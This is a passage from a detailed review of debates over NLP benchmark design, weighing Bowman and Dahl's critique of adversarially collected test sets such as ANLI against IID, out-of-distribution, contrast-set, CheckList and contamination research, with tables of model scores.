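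Adversarial selection starts from one of these sources and keeps the examples that the target model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl concede that this can remove examples that are easy because of trivial artefacts, which helps with the third condition. Their objection, which concerns the other two conditions, is that selection is "mode-seeking" where a test should be "mass-covering". In statistics, a mass-covering approximation of a distribution spreads over everything the original contains, while a mode-seeking one concentrates on a few of its peaks. Adversarial selection concentrates on a few kinds of failure, and it can drop skills that the task requires but that the target model already handles well.

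If the target model handles negation well, for example, few examples that depend on negation will remain in the test set. A later model that handles negation badly would then lose almost no points on the test, although it would do worse at the task. An ordinary test set would still contain those examples, so the later model would score lower on it.

Adversarial filtering can only remove examples, so if crowdworkers rarely wrote about time or belief, it cannot add the missing examples. People who write new examples to fool a model can add them, but they have a reason to do so only where the model is weak.

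In the paper, Bowman and Dahl write cautiously that selection "can" eliminate skills and tends to reduce diversity "if left unchecked". Dynabench's founders did propose checks, which were to score models on all earlier rounds and on ordinary tests. A researcher who downloads only ANLI's test sets doesn't have that protection. Bowman and Dahl were blunter in slides for a 2021 talk about the paper, where they wrote that collection with a model in the loop "does nothing to ensure validity". That goes too far, given what they concede about artefacts in the paper. Their claim about lost diversity was also an assertion at this stage, because they did not compare the contents of a selected test set with those of an ordinary one.

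### Labels and sample size

The abstract claims broadly that adversarial collection does not meaningfully address the causes of benchmarks' failures, but the paper argues this in detail only for validity. For the other criteria, it explains what is wrong with ordinary benchmarks and leaves readers to work out why adversarial selection would not help.

Bowman and Dahl list careless mistakes, unclear instructions and disputed cases as sources of unreliable labels. To show that disputed cases are common, they cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that about 20% of the examples across several NLI datasets were significantly ambiguous. Selecting examples that models fail could make this worse. When a label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to have failed, so anyone who collects failures will also collect bad labels. People can catch many of these by rechecking, as ANLI's checkers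 did, but a filter that runs without a new round of checking will leave them in.

The strongest argument for adversarial selection is statistical power. Bowman and Dahl themselves say that a hard, reliable test can be fairly small, while a test that models find easy has to be much larger to detect the remaining differences, and adversarial selection does make tests harder. They have to answer that the difficulty must come from the task, since a precise measurement of the wrong thing is no use. So even on statistical power, their argument depends on what they say about validity.

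### Social bias and the hate speech rounds

Bowman and Dahl use word embeddings to show why a benchmark should not reward prejudice. If a model's embedding of "lawyer" is closer to "Scott" than to "Keisha", systems built on that model are likely to reinforce racial and gender bias.

They do not think anyone can remove all such bias from a test, because no list of biases would satisfy everybody. Managers in the United States sometimes discriminate by Indian caste, for instance, and an American researcher could easily overlook it. Choosing which groups to include, or not to test for a bias at all, is a political decision. They therefore recommend auxiliary tests, each written by experts to isolate one kind of bias. Developers would run these alongside the main benchmark, and its maintainers could add new ones as norms changed.

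The paper does not discuss whether adversarial collection could do this, but in principle it could help. If a target model relies on a stereotype, writers can fool it with examples that go against the stereotype, and a test made of those examples would penalise other models that rely on the same stereotype. The hate speech project on Dynabench is the best evidence that something like this can work.

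Hate speech classifiers often react to the mere mention of a group, and may flag harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" because those words appear so often in the toxic part of the training data. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write roughly 41,000 entries over four rounds, a little over half of them hateful. The first target model made errors on 54.7% of the entries and the last on 27.7%.

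On HateCheck, the separate set of diagnostic tests, the first target model scored 60%. The second caught 91% of the hateful entries but correctly passed only 67% of the harmless ones. The fourth and final model scored 95% and 93%, so it was much less likely to mistake a harmless sentence for abuse. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored 90% and 48%. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck is not fully independent of their data, because in the second round they advised annotators on weaknesses known from earlier research, and HateCheck tests for similar ones.

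This counts against the broad claim that adversarial collection does not address the causes of bad benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about test sets like ANLI's, because Vidgen and colleagues also kept the entries that did not fool the target model. The fourth target model scored about 76 out of 100 on the test set from its own round, on a measure that gives hateful and harmless entries equal weight. The model would have scored zero if the test set had contained only entries it got wrong.

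Much of the work also did not depend on a target model. In the last three rounds, half the entries were minimal edits that annotators wrote without seeing how the model responded. Each edit turned a hateful sentence into a harmless one or the reverse, for example by negating an attack to get "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Annotators also had a list of 29 identities to cover, and in the final round each researched an assigned group, including neutral discussions of it. When annotators began reusing one sentence and changing only the group, the organisers banned the practice.

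These are close to the expert interventions that Bowman and Dahl recommend. The project had no comparison group of equally well-trained annotators working without a target model, so we can't tell how much the model contributed. It also had to make the political choices that Bowman and Dahl describe, and it excluded abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals from its definition of hate.

Bowman's group at New York University later built its own auxiliary test. *BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, contains 58,492 examples generated from templates that the researchers wrote by hand, each based on a documented bias. Every template has a passage that leaves a question open and extra text that settles it. In one example, the question is who was not comfortable using the phone, and the options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined". The passage alone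 doesn't settle this, so a model that picks the grandfather is probably relying on a stereotype about age. With the extra text, researchers can also see whether a bias overrides an answer that the passage supports.

Writing such tests has been easier than getting developers to report the results. SuperGLUE required teams to run its gender-bias check before they could see their other scores, but Bowman and Dahl note that a large majority of papers, including those on T5 and DeBERTa, left the result out. They suggest new norms for peer review, leaderboards that show only a combined score, and even professional licensing, but admit they see no clear institution to enforce any of this.

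According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on responsible AI benchmarks. Most frontier models have no reported results on fairness benchmarks, according to AI News. Anthropic is an exception, since its 2026 report on one of its models includes a section on BBQ.

### Experts, repeated labels and the cost

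To improve validity, Bowman and Dahl want experts to work with crowdworkers. Experts can add examples to a finished dataset where they see gaps or artefacts, or they can step in while people are still writing examples. Bowman and Dahl's example to follow for the second approach is *OCNLI*, a Chinese NLI dataset by Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020).

Hu and colleagues hired 145 university students of Chinese and other languages, who wrote about 56,000 pairs under four sets of instructions. One group followed the MultiNLI procedure and wrote one hypothesis per label. The other groups wrote three per label, on the theory that people use up the obvious ideas first. To measure difficulty, Hu and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model only on a machine translation of MultiNLI and tested it on the pairs.

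| Instructions | RoBERTa accuracy (%) | Pairs on which all five labels agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis per label | 78.9 | 62.1 |
| Three per label | 77.3 | 63.5 |
| Three per label, with a bonus for variety and for avoiding negation | 71.3 | 57.2 |
| Three per label, with negation allowed in only one contradiction | 70.8 | 57.6 |

The extra instructions made the pairs about eight points harder without a target model, but slightly lowered agreement. Bowman and Dahl cite this as proof that small interventions can significantly improve data quality. The result for artefacts is disappointing, though. A model given only the hypotheses scored about 65% on OCNLI's test set, compared with 62% for a similar model on MultiNLI, even though all the test pairs came from the two groups with extra instructions. When Hu and colleagues restricted negation, writers turned to other words. In that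 group, one Chinese word for "only" appeared in 216 hypotheses, 179 of which were contradictions.

A controlled experiment by Bowman's group had similar results. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided crowdworkers into three groups, each of which wrote 3,500 pairs a week for five weeks. The first group worked the same way MultiNLI's writers had. Linguists examined the second group's data every week, banned words that gave away the label, and offered small bonuses for challenges such as writing a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise. The third group had the same guidance and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

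By the end, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on pairs from the unguided group and 82% on pairs from the group with linguists. Hypothesis-only models also did worse on the guided data, although they still beat chance. Models trained on the guided data did no better on MultiNLI or ANLI, but that result concerns training, so it does not show that the guided pairs make a poor test. Guidance raised the cost per pair by 31%, and the chatroom raised it by 59% with no measurable benefit. So the evidence at the time supported the view that experts can reduce the faults they look for, but nobody had shown that the result was a valid benchmark.

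Bowman and Dahl recommend asking several people to label every test example. Benchmark makers can then discard the ambiguous examples, accept more than one answer, or ask models to predict how people's answers will split. Discarding is easiest, but it could remove real features of language along with the bad questions, so Bowman and Dahl suggest writing multiple-choice questions in which one answer is debatable and the others are plainly wrong.

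All this costs money, especially if the test must also be large. They estimate that an NLI pair takes at least a minute to write and 45 seconds to label. A pair with ten labels would take eight and a half minutes, or about $2.13 at $15 an hour. A test of 500,000 pairs would cost about $1.06 million, or $1.18 million if a tenth of the pairs had to be discarded because annotators disagreed. Marketplace fees would be extra, and more careful work could raise the total greatly.

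Bowman and Dahl reply that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, cost more than $10 million by public estimates, and that researchers also waste money when they can't measure progress. They accept that such investments would be rare and would favour English and a few other well-funded languages. Their own proposal might cost more than Dynabench, so their case against Dynabench is not based on its cost.

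### "Unfixably broken"

Bowman's criticism became harsher over the following year. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned against research that makes models look weaker than they are and named adversarial test sets as one cause. Some papers had cited ANLI scores as evidence about language models in general, for example that they ignore negation, without mentioning that ANLI's examples were written to fool a particular model.

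Bowman argued that absolute scores on adversarial tests are "meaningless" as measures of capability. Many disagreements about labels are matters of judgment, so even a careful person will sometimes differ from the majority. A test built only from those cases would give that person a score of 0%. ANLI's writers searched for the model's errors but not for humans' errors, so comparing human and model scores on ANLI is unfair. In this paper, Bowman did not address whether adversarial tests could still rank models correctly.

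In July 2022, Bowman gave an invited talk at the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC) titled *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He argued that adversarial collection is "unfixably broken" as a way of creating test sets, because the results measure neither absolute nor relative performance. He still called it promising for collecting training data, analysing how models behave, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. His abstract limits the criticism to static datasets for evaluating or comparing future models, so it applies more directly to ANLI's downloadable test sets than to Dynabench's plan for endless new rounds.

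Bowman's word "unfixably" is stronger than his evidence. He based his claim about rankings on experiments from a paper he wrote with Phang and others, in which they said their findings "do not preclude the viability" of adversarial methods for evaluation. The experiments showed that rankings can go wrong, but they did not test every way of preventing it.

The talk also made the alternative look less demanding. In 2021, Bowman had spoken of needing more than 100,000 examples for a test that would still be useful once models passed 98%. In the talk, he recommended building hard tests "the slow, simple way" and said they could be smaller. He explained that pretrained models no longer needed a large training set with every benchmark, and that developers were doing less tuning, so a small test set was safer than before. Without a training set, a test can't literally be IID. Under what remains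 of the original proposal, researchers should decide which features of language and which subjects matter, hire careful workers to write a representative sample, and check it thoroughly.

He still allowed some use of adversarial methods in this process. Researchers could study the examples that fool models to decide what a new test should cover, then collect ordinary examples of those things. They could also select questions that unqualified people get wrong, which still selects for difficulty but doesn't build one model's quirks into the test.

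## Positions between the two

In their paper's abstract, Bowman and Dahl criticise "adversarially-constructed, out-of-distribution test sets", as though the two properties always went together. A test set is adversarial because of how someone selected its examples and out-of-distribution because of where those examples came from, so it can be one without the other.

| | Same source and procedure as the training data | Different source or procedure |
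|---|---|---|
| Not chosen by a model's errors | SNLI's test set | MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres |
| Chosen by a target model's errors | WinoGrande, for a model trained only on questions that AFLite kept | ANLI, for a model trained on SNLI |

Several researchers distrusted IID tests and wanted out-of-distribution ones, but they did not want a model's errors to decide which examples went in. Bowman and Dahl's argument that a developer can win by making different errors applies only to adversarial tests, because it depends on the test leaving out whatever the target model got right.

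Broad use of the word "adversarial" has blurred the difference. In *Adversarial testing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Potts (2020) used the word for any test on examples that a developer knows or suspects will be difficult. He added that such a test need not be adversarial in itself, and might just check whether a system can handle negation, number words or a new genre.

### Linzen's argument against IID tests

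*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) made the most direct case against testing on the training distribution. When researchers split a dataset at random, any pattern in the training part will also roughly hold in the test part, so a model that has learned the pattern instead of the skill can still score well. For example, a model can gain points by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", even though "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

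Linzen proposes "normative evaluation", in which experts write controlled examples of how anyone who understands the task should answer, and make them difficult to solve with shortcuts. He distinguishes this from adversarial evaluation because the experts describe correct behaviour rather than look for one system's weaknesses. He also wants benchmarks to be used only for testing, with developers teaching a model the format of a task from a different dataset.

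Linzen disagrees with Bowman and Dahl partly because their goals differ. He wants models that learn language as people do, and he estimates that Google's T5 trained on about 130 billion words, while a person hears fewer than 100 million before adulthood. Bowman and Dahl set data efficiency aside and focus on cases where someone wants excellent performance on a task and will collect whatever data that takes. For that purpose, training on examples like those in the test is acceptable.

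The other part of the disagreement is whether anyone can remove enough artefacts from a dataset to make IID testing safe. Bowman and Dahl want test sets that meet this standard, but Linzen doubts that researchers will ever build a benchmark without unintended regularities. The attempts at repair so far support Linzen's view, since hypothesis-only models still beat chance on pairs written under a linguist's guidance.

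### HANS

The best-known test of the kind Linzen wanted is HANS, which he built with McCoy and colleagues. They suspected that NLI models follow three shortcuts, answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, contains the hypothesis as an unbroken string, or contains it as a complete grammatical unit.

"The doctor near the actor danced", for instance, contains the string "the actor danced" but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues turned sentences like this into templates and used a program to fill in the nouns and verbs. For each of three shortcuts, they wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. Where an example depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant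 constructions in MultiNLI's training set, so that a model would not fail just because it had never seen those constructions.

They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. All four were almost always right when the shortcut worked. When it didn't, they scored below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have scored 50%. Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, answering 76% correctly, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so sentence difficulty doesn't explain why the models' errors were concentrated in one half. Three linguists averaged 97%.

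McCoy and colleagues chose their templates by reasoning about shortcuts, so a model that did not use those shortcuts could have passed. BERT's near-zero scores here were therefore not guaranteed by the selection, unlike its 0% on ANLI's first round, which kept only examples that BERT got wrong.

Potts points out that a failure like this may be the fault of the training data and not of the model. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 pairs of the same types as those in HANS, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, to the training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, so it had been able to learn the right rule. Its score on MultiNLI's test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. This is strong evidence for testing outside the training distribution, because IID test scores barely differed between a model that relied on the shortcuts and one that mostly didn't.

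The same experiment shows that developers can train for HANS. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of the missing types but scored 0% on one. It had apparently learned a new shortcut from the remaining types.

### Contrast sets

HANS covers a narrow range of sentences. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) stayed closer to the original benchmarks. An expert, usually one of the dataset's creators, takes an ordinary test example and makes a small edit that normally changes the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

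One of their datasets pairs a sentence with two photographs, and the model must decide whether the sentence is true. In one example, the sentence correctly states that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", changing the dogs to cats, or replacing a photograph makes it false. Most of the sentence stays the same, so a model that got the original right by relying on an artefact in the unchanged words would now answer incorrectly.

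Gardner and colleagues report both accuracy on the edited examples and "contrast consistency", the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. Suppose each set has one example whose correct answer is "true" and one whose correct answer is "false". A model that gives the same answer to both will get half the examples right, but its consistency will be zero.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (Gardner et al., 2020) built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The paper also tested people on four of the datasets.

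| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

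The people tested were members of the research team, who answered examples they had not written. Their scores fell almost seven points on Quoref, so some of the model's drop there probably comes from harder or less clear questions. On the other three datasets, the edits lowered people's scores much less than the models' scores.

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing because a model in the loop "can bias the data to the failures of a particular model". Their contrast sets still have some of this selection, though. They report that the makers of Quoref and of DROP, another of their ten datasets, used models to remove easy questions, and the contrast sets start from the questions that remained. They also added reasoning steps to some DROP questions, which fits poorly with their advice that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges.

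Gardner et al. (2020) acknowledge that contrast sets can only reveal failures, since a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody made. The method takes little work, however. For many datasets, one person can produce 1,000 examples in about a week.

### CheckList and the objection to experts

CheckList, the software-style testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues, is a procedure for writing tests and not a fixed set of examples. The tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, or fairness. The columns are three kinds of test:

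- **Minimum functionality:** simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a sentiment model should not call negative.
- **Invariance:** a change that should make no difference, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- **Directional expectation:** a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

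The last two kinds need no labels, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change. Templates and word lists produce hundreds of examples from each idea. In a trial, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

The results can separate models that score similarly on an ordinary test. BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard set of film reviews. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on at least 90% of these sentences. All these figures are from 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence about current models.

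Bowman and Dahl worry that experts favour the features of language they already study, so a benchmark of expert-written examples would direct progress towards those features and miss others. The concern applies to all of this work. They accept expert-written sets for diagnosing particular failures. They view contrast sets more favourably because crowdworkers supply the starting examples and experts only fill the gaps, but this works only if the starting examples are varied and difficult enough.

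The papers by Linzen and by Gardner and colleagues appeared before Bowman and Dahl's but contain a reply to it. Linzen concedes that experts cost more than crowdworkers but expects the gain in quality to be worth it. Gardner and colleagues argue that a dataset's designers know best what it should test, and that edits to existing examples stay close to the original material. They admit that even experts will not find every gap. Ribeiro and colleagues call their list of capabilities a starting point to which users should add.

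This is a good defence of using expert tests to find faults, but a weaker one of using them to rank models overall, since someone still has to decide how much negation should count compared with, say, the order of events. Linzen does want to rank models by their scores on such tests, on a "Generalization Leaderboard" that would also report results for each phenomenon. McCoy and colleagues ask only that researchers use a test outside the training distribution alongside the usual one.

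### When only the source of the text changes

Researchers can also test models outside the training distribution without writing trick sentences. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia paragraphs. They followed SQuAD's original procedure almost exactly, using new Wikipedia paragraphs for one set and other kinds of text for the other three. They tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's leaderboard on the new sets. The scores are F1, which measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

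| New test set | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Fit with original SQuAD scores (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line through the old scores accounts for, so a value near 1 means the two sets of scores move together. They largely did, since most models kept roughly their places, although the best model on SQuAD fell to fifth on the Amazon reviews. These results partly support each side. The ordinary test set ranked models well even for text it did not contain, as Bowman and Dahl would hope, but it greatly overstated how well they would do on that text.

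Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison with an earlier attack on SQuAD models, in which a program adds a distracting sentence to the passage. In Potts's example, the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway, but after the program added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean". The program writes up to five such sentences for each question. In one version of the attack, each model is tested on the sentence that lowers its score most, and R² fell to 0.73. In the other, the program picks a sentence at random, regardless of the model, and R² was only 0.79.

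Most of the disagreement with the original scores therefore came from the kind of change, and choosing sentences by the models' errors added little. But this test used each model's own worst sentence. A fixed test set made from one model's errors might change the rankings more.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift, which helps explain the difference between Amazon reviews and distracting sentences. Under "diversity shift", the inputs are new but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Under "correlation shift", a cue that worked in training stops working or reverses. Amazon reviews are mostly diversity shift, and HANS is a clear case of correlation shift. Two models can depend on a cue to very different degrees and still score the same as long as the cue works, so their IID scores cannot predict how they will do when the cue fails.

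*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that any two out-of-distribution tests will tend to correlate simply because models that score better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. It therefore controls statistically for the score on familiar data and checks whether the two tests still correlate. Without that step, a good result on Reddit posts is weak evidence that a model would also resist the shortcuts in HANS.

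### What "IID" means for current models

All these experiments began with a model trained on a benchmark's own training set. Developers now train a model on an enormous collection of text, teach it to follow instructions, and usually test it on benchmarks without training it on those benchmarks' training sets. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, still define out-of-distribution data by comparison with the training data. To apply that definition, researchers need to know what was in the training data, and most developers don't publish it.

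The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data was never sharp. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization*, proposed grading every test example by its similarity to the training data and giving the least similar group three times the weight of the most similar. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, treats its material as out-of-distribution because, for at least 90% of open models, its estimate of the overlap with their training data is 5% or less. Nobody outside the companies that build closed models can make the same measurement for those models.

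Developers can also make the training data more like the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favours the most similar ones for training. The benchmark influences what the model learns, but this is not copying, because even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples.

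Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. No standard method for removing test items from training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

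They then measured the effect with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that had no duplicates in the data they searched. They split its 250 questions in half and wrote four duplicates of each question in one half. They mixed these 500 items into 10,000 training examples to match the rate they had estimated for real training data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without the duplicates.

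In a separate experiment with more concentrated training, Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on both halves of MuSR and nothing on a related set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, which closely resembles Linzen's complaint about IID tests. The evidence is imperfect, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles anyway, and training on duplicates of MBPP problems did improve its score on another programming benchmark. The researchers recommend reporting a related control benchmark beside each main one and being suspicious when only the main score rises.

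Another difficulty is that models have had unequal practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings disagreed when the models took the tests directly, but agreed much better after every model had first adapted to each benchmark. In the past, benchmarks' training sets provided this equal preparation. The result is a problem for Linzen's test-only rule, since models that have never practised on a benchmark may still differ in how much they have practised on similar tasks.

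For current models, it is better to replace "is this test IID?" with two questions. Are the examples a representative sample of the task, and how closely does a given model's training data resemble them? The answer to the second can differ between models and change when a developer gathers new data. Adversarial selection depends only on what the target model got wrong, so Bowman and Dahl's objection to it applies unchanged to current models.

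Some researchers argue that generalising to unfamiliar data matters less than it used to, because developers can add every common task to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues accept covering all common tasks in training as a valid goal, but they ask developers who pursue it to say so. They also doubt that it would be equivalent in practice to handling new problems.

### Uses of an adversary that both camps accept

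Bowman and Dahl object to test sets made from one model's errors, but not to attacking models in general. The competitions they propose would in effect compare how often each system is fooled. Because every system would be attacked, none would gain an advantage from being unlike a single target model.

The version of the SQuAD attack that gives each model the sentence it handles worst is a small automatic contest of this kind. It takes little work to repeat for a new model, but it uses only one kind of attack. People can try many kinds, but organisers have to hire them again for every new system. Using people therefore suits a comparison of a known set of models, which Bowman accepts, better than an open leaderboard.

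Both camps also use models to find out what to test. Gardner and colleagues think it acceptable to try a few early edits on a model to learn which phenomena deserve attention, as long as the experts then write the real examples without seeing its answers. Bowman similarly suggests studying the examples that fool models before designing a test. The model then influences the topics but not the individual examples. A skill that current models have mastered may still be left out of the test. A grid of capabilities like CheckList's, drawn up before anyone consults a model, would reduce that risk.

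Nearly everyone in the debate would pair adversarial tests with ordinary or expert-written ones. Linzen wants adversarial filtering to continue alongside expert tests. The proposals from Dynabench's founders and from Bowman and Dahl each combine an adversarial part with an ordinary one. Some benchmark makers filter with models they do not plan to evaluate. The remaining dispute is whether a fixed set of one model's errors should count towards another model's rank.

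## Whether adversarial test sets compare models fairly

Bowman and Dahl's warning that a developer can win by being different from the target turns on how many errors two models share. Suppose a test set consists of everything that target model A gets wrong. A scores zero, and any other model M scores

score of M = 1 − P(M is wrong, given that A is wrong)

Only the errors that M shares with A lower its score.

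Suppose models A and B each get 100 of a task's 1,000 examples wrong, with 40 errors in common. Model C is weaker and gets 150 wrong, but it shares only 30 errors with A.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Correct on all 1,000 | Correct on A's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 90% | 60% |
| C | 150 | 30 | 85% | 70% |

Model C ranks first on the adversarial test set, although it is the worst of the three models at the task. It makes 120 errors on the 900 examples that A got right, twice as many as B, but none of these errors count because the test set excludes those examples.

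If a model's errors were unrelated to A's, it would be as accurate on the examples A gets wrong as on the whole task. B would then score 90% and C 85%, and the ranking would be right. In the example, however, B is wrong four times as often on A's errors as on the whole task (40% against 10%), while C is wrong only twice as often (30% against 15%). Some increase is normal, since some examples are hard for every model, but the ranking is wrong because the increase is so much larger for B.

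In practice, some pairs of models share more errors than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 349 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, coming from the same company was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and having the same architecture was associated with nearly 8 points more. In a second dataset, two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often. These results make it likely that a test set built from one model's errors is hardest on that model's relatives, although the study measured matching wrong answers and the formula counts any wrong answer.

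### Changing the target model

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of target model matters by filtering the same test examples with 18 different targets, then ranking all 18 models on each filtered set. The models included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The examples came from the datasets MultiNLI, SNLI, Cosmos and SocialIQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about social situations.

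AFLite normally filters a dataset before the split into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues adapted it to filter only the test examples. They trained its simple classifiers on training examples alone and used them to score the test examples as well. In each pass, they removed every test example with a predictability score of at least 0.75, without the usual limit on the number removed per pass. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the test examples.

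They also kept the filtering models separate from the models they ranked. The embeddings came from copies of the target model trained on a tenth of the NLI training data, or on 5,000 questions for the other two datasets. They trained the ranked models afresh on the full training sets. A model could therefore score above zero on a set that its own partly trained copy had filtered, so this is an easier test than scoring a model on its own errors.

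Filtering with stronger target models made the test sets harder for almost every model. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI examples. After filtering with the strongest target, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score 33%. The rankings also changed with the target. Strong targets changed them substantially on the two NLI datasets. On Cosmos and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to score higher, though their order was not consistent.

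Phang and colleagues then compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set filtered by a model with the same pretraining. Nearly all the models ranked lower on the filtered set, typically by several places, and none ranked higher.

The paper offers two explanations for the unstable rankings. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or filtering against a strong model may leave mostly examples on which every model is close to guessing, so that small random differences decide the order. The second explanation is plausible for NLI. On a set of 1,000 examples, a score of 40% has a sampling error of about three points either way. If 18 models are spread between 35% and 45%, neighbours are on average only 0.6 points apart.

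But random noise can't easily explain why related models fell. If filtering only shuffled the ranking, models near the bottom would rise about as often as models near the top fell. None rose, which suggests that filtering penalizes models for sharing the target's pretraining.

### Noise and family ties in MMLU-Pro

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, found both effects in a much larger group of models. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. To build MMLU-Pro, a harder version, its developers removed the questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and later reviewed the rest. Li identified the original MMLU questions that survived and compared model rankings on those with rankings on the full set.

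The first comparison covered five models from the panel and 70 unrelated ones. Of the 2,775 possible pairs, 261 changed order on the surviving questions, compared with only 16 to 39 on random selections of the same size. Most of the changes involved weak models whose scores had dropped to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random selections. Filtering barely affected the ranking of unrelated models that could still do the questions.

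Li then added 79 models that other developers had built from the panel's models. This produced 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance. In every reversal, the model that lost its lead was derived from one of two Llama 2 models, and the Llama 2 family had held four of the panel's eight votes.

Difficulty doesn't account for the whole effect. Li drew random sets of MMLU questions with about the same mix of subjects, difficulty and correct answer letters as the surviving questions. Li then compared 770 pairs of models, each made up of a descendant of the smaller Llama 2 model and an unrelated model. The random sets changed the order of 34 to 44 pairs, while the surviving questions changed the order of 315. But the surviving questions were still slightly harder than the random sets, and Li could not separate the effect of the panel's choices from that of the later review.

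This partly supports both of Phang and colleagues' readings. The order of unrelated models that score near the guessing level is mostly noise. A model family that dominates the panel does worse relative to other models for a different reason, which an analyst could still miss after discarding every model near the guessing level.

### ANLI's scores by model

People wrote the examples in ANLI, so the selection worked differently. Nie and colleagues published scores for the two target models, BERT and RoBERTa, and for XLNet, a strong non-target model with a different design.

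| Model and training data | Round 1 (target: BERT) | Round 2 (target: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (target: RoBERTa) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI only | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT, all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

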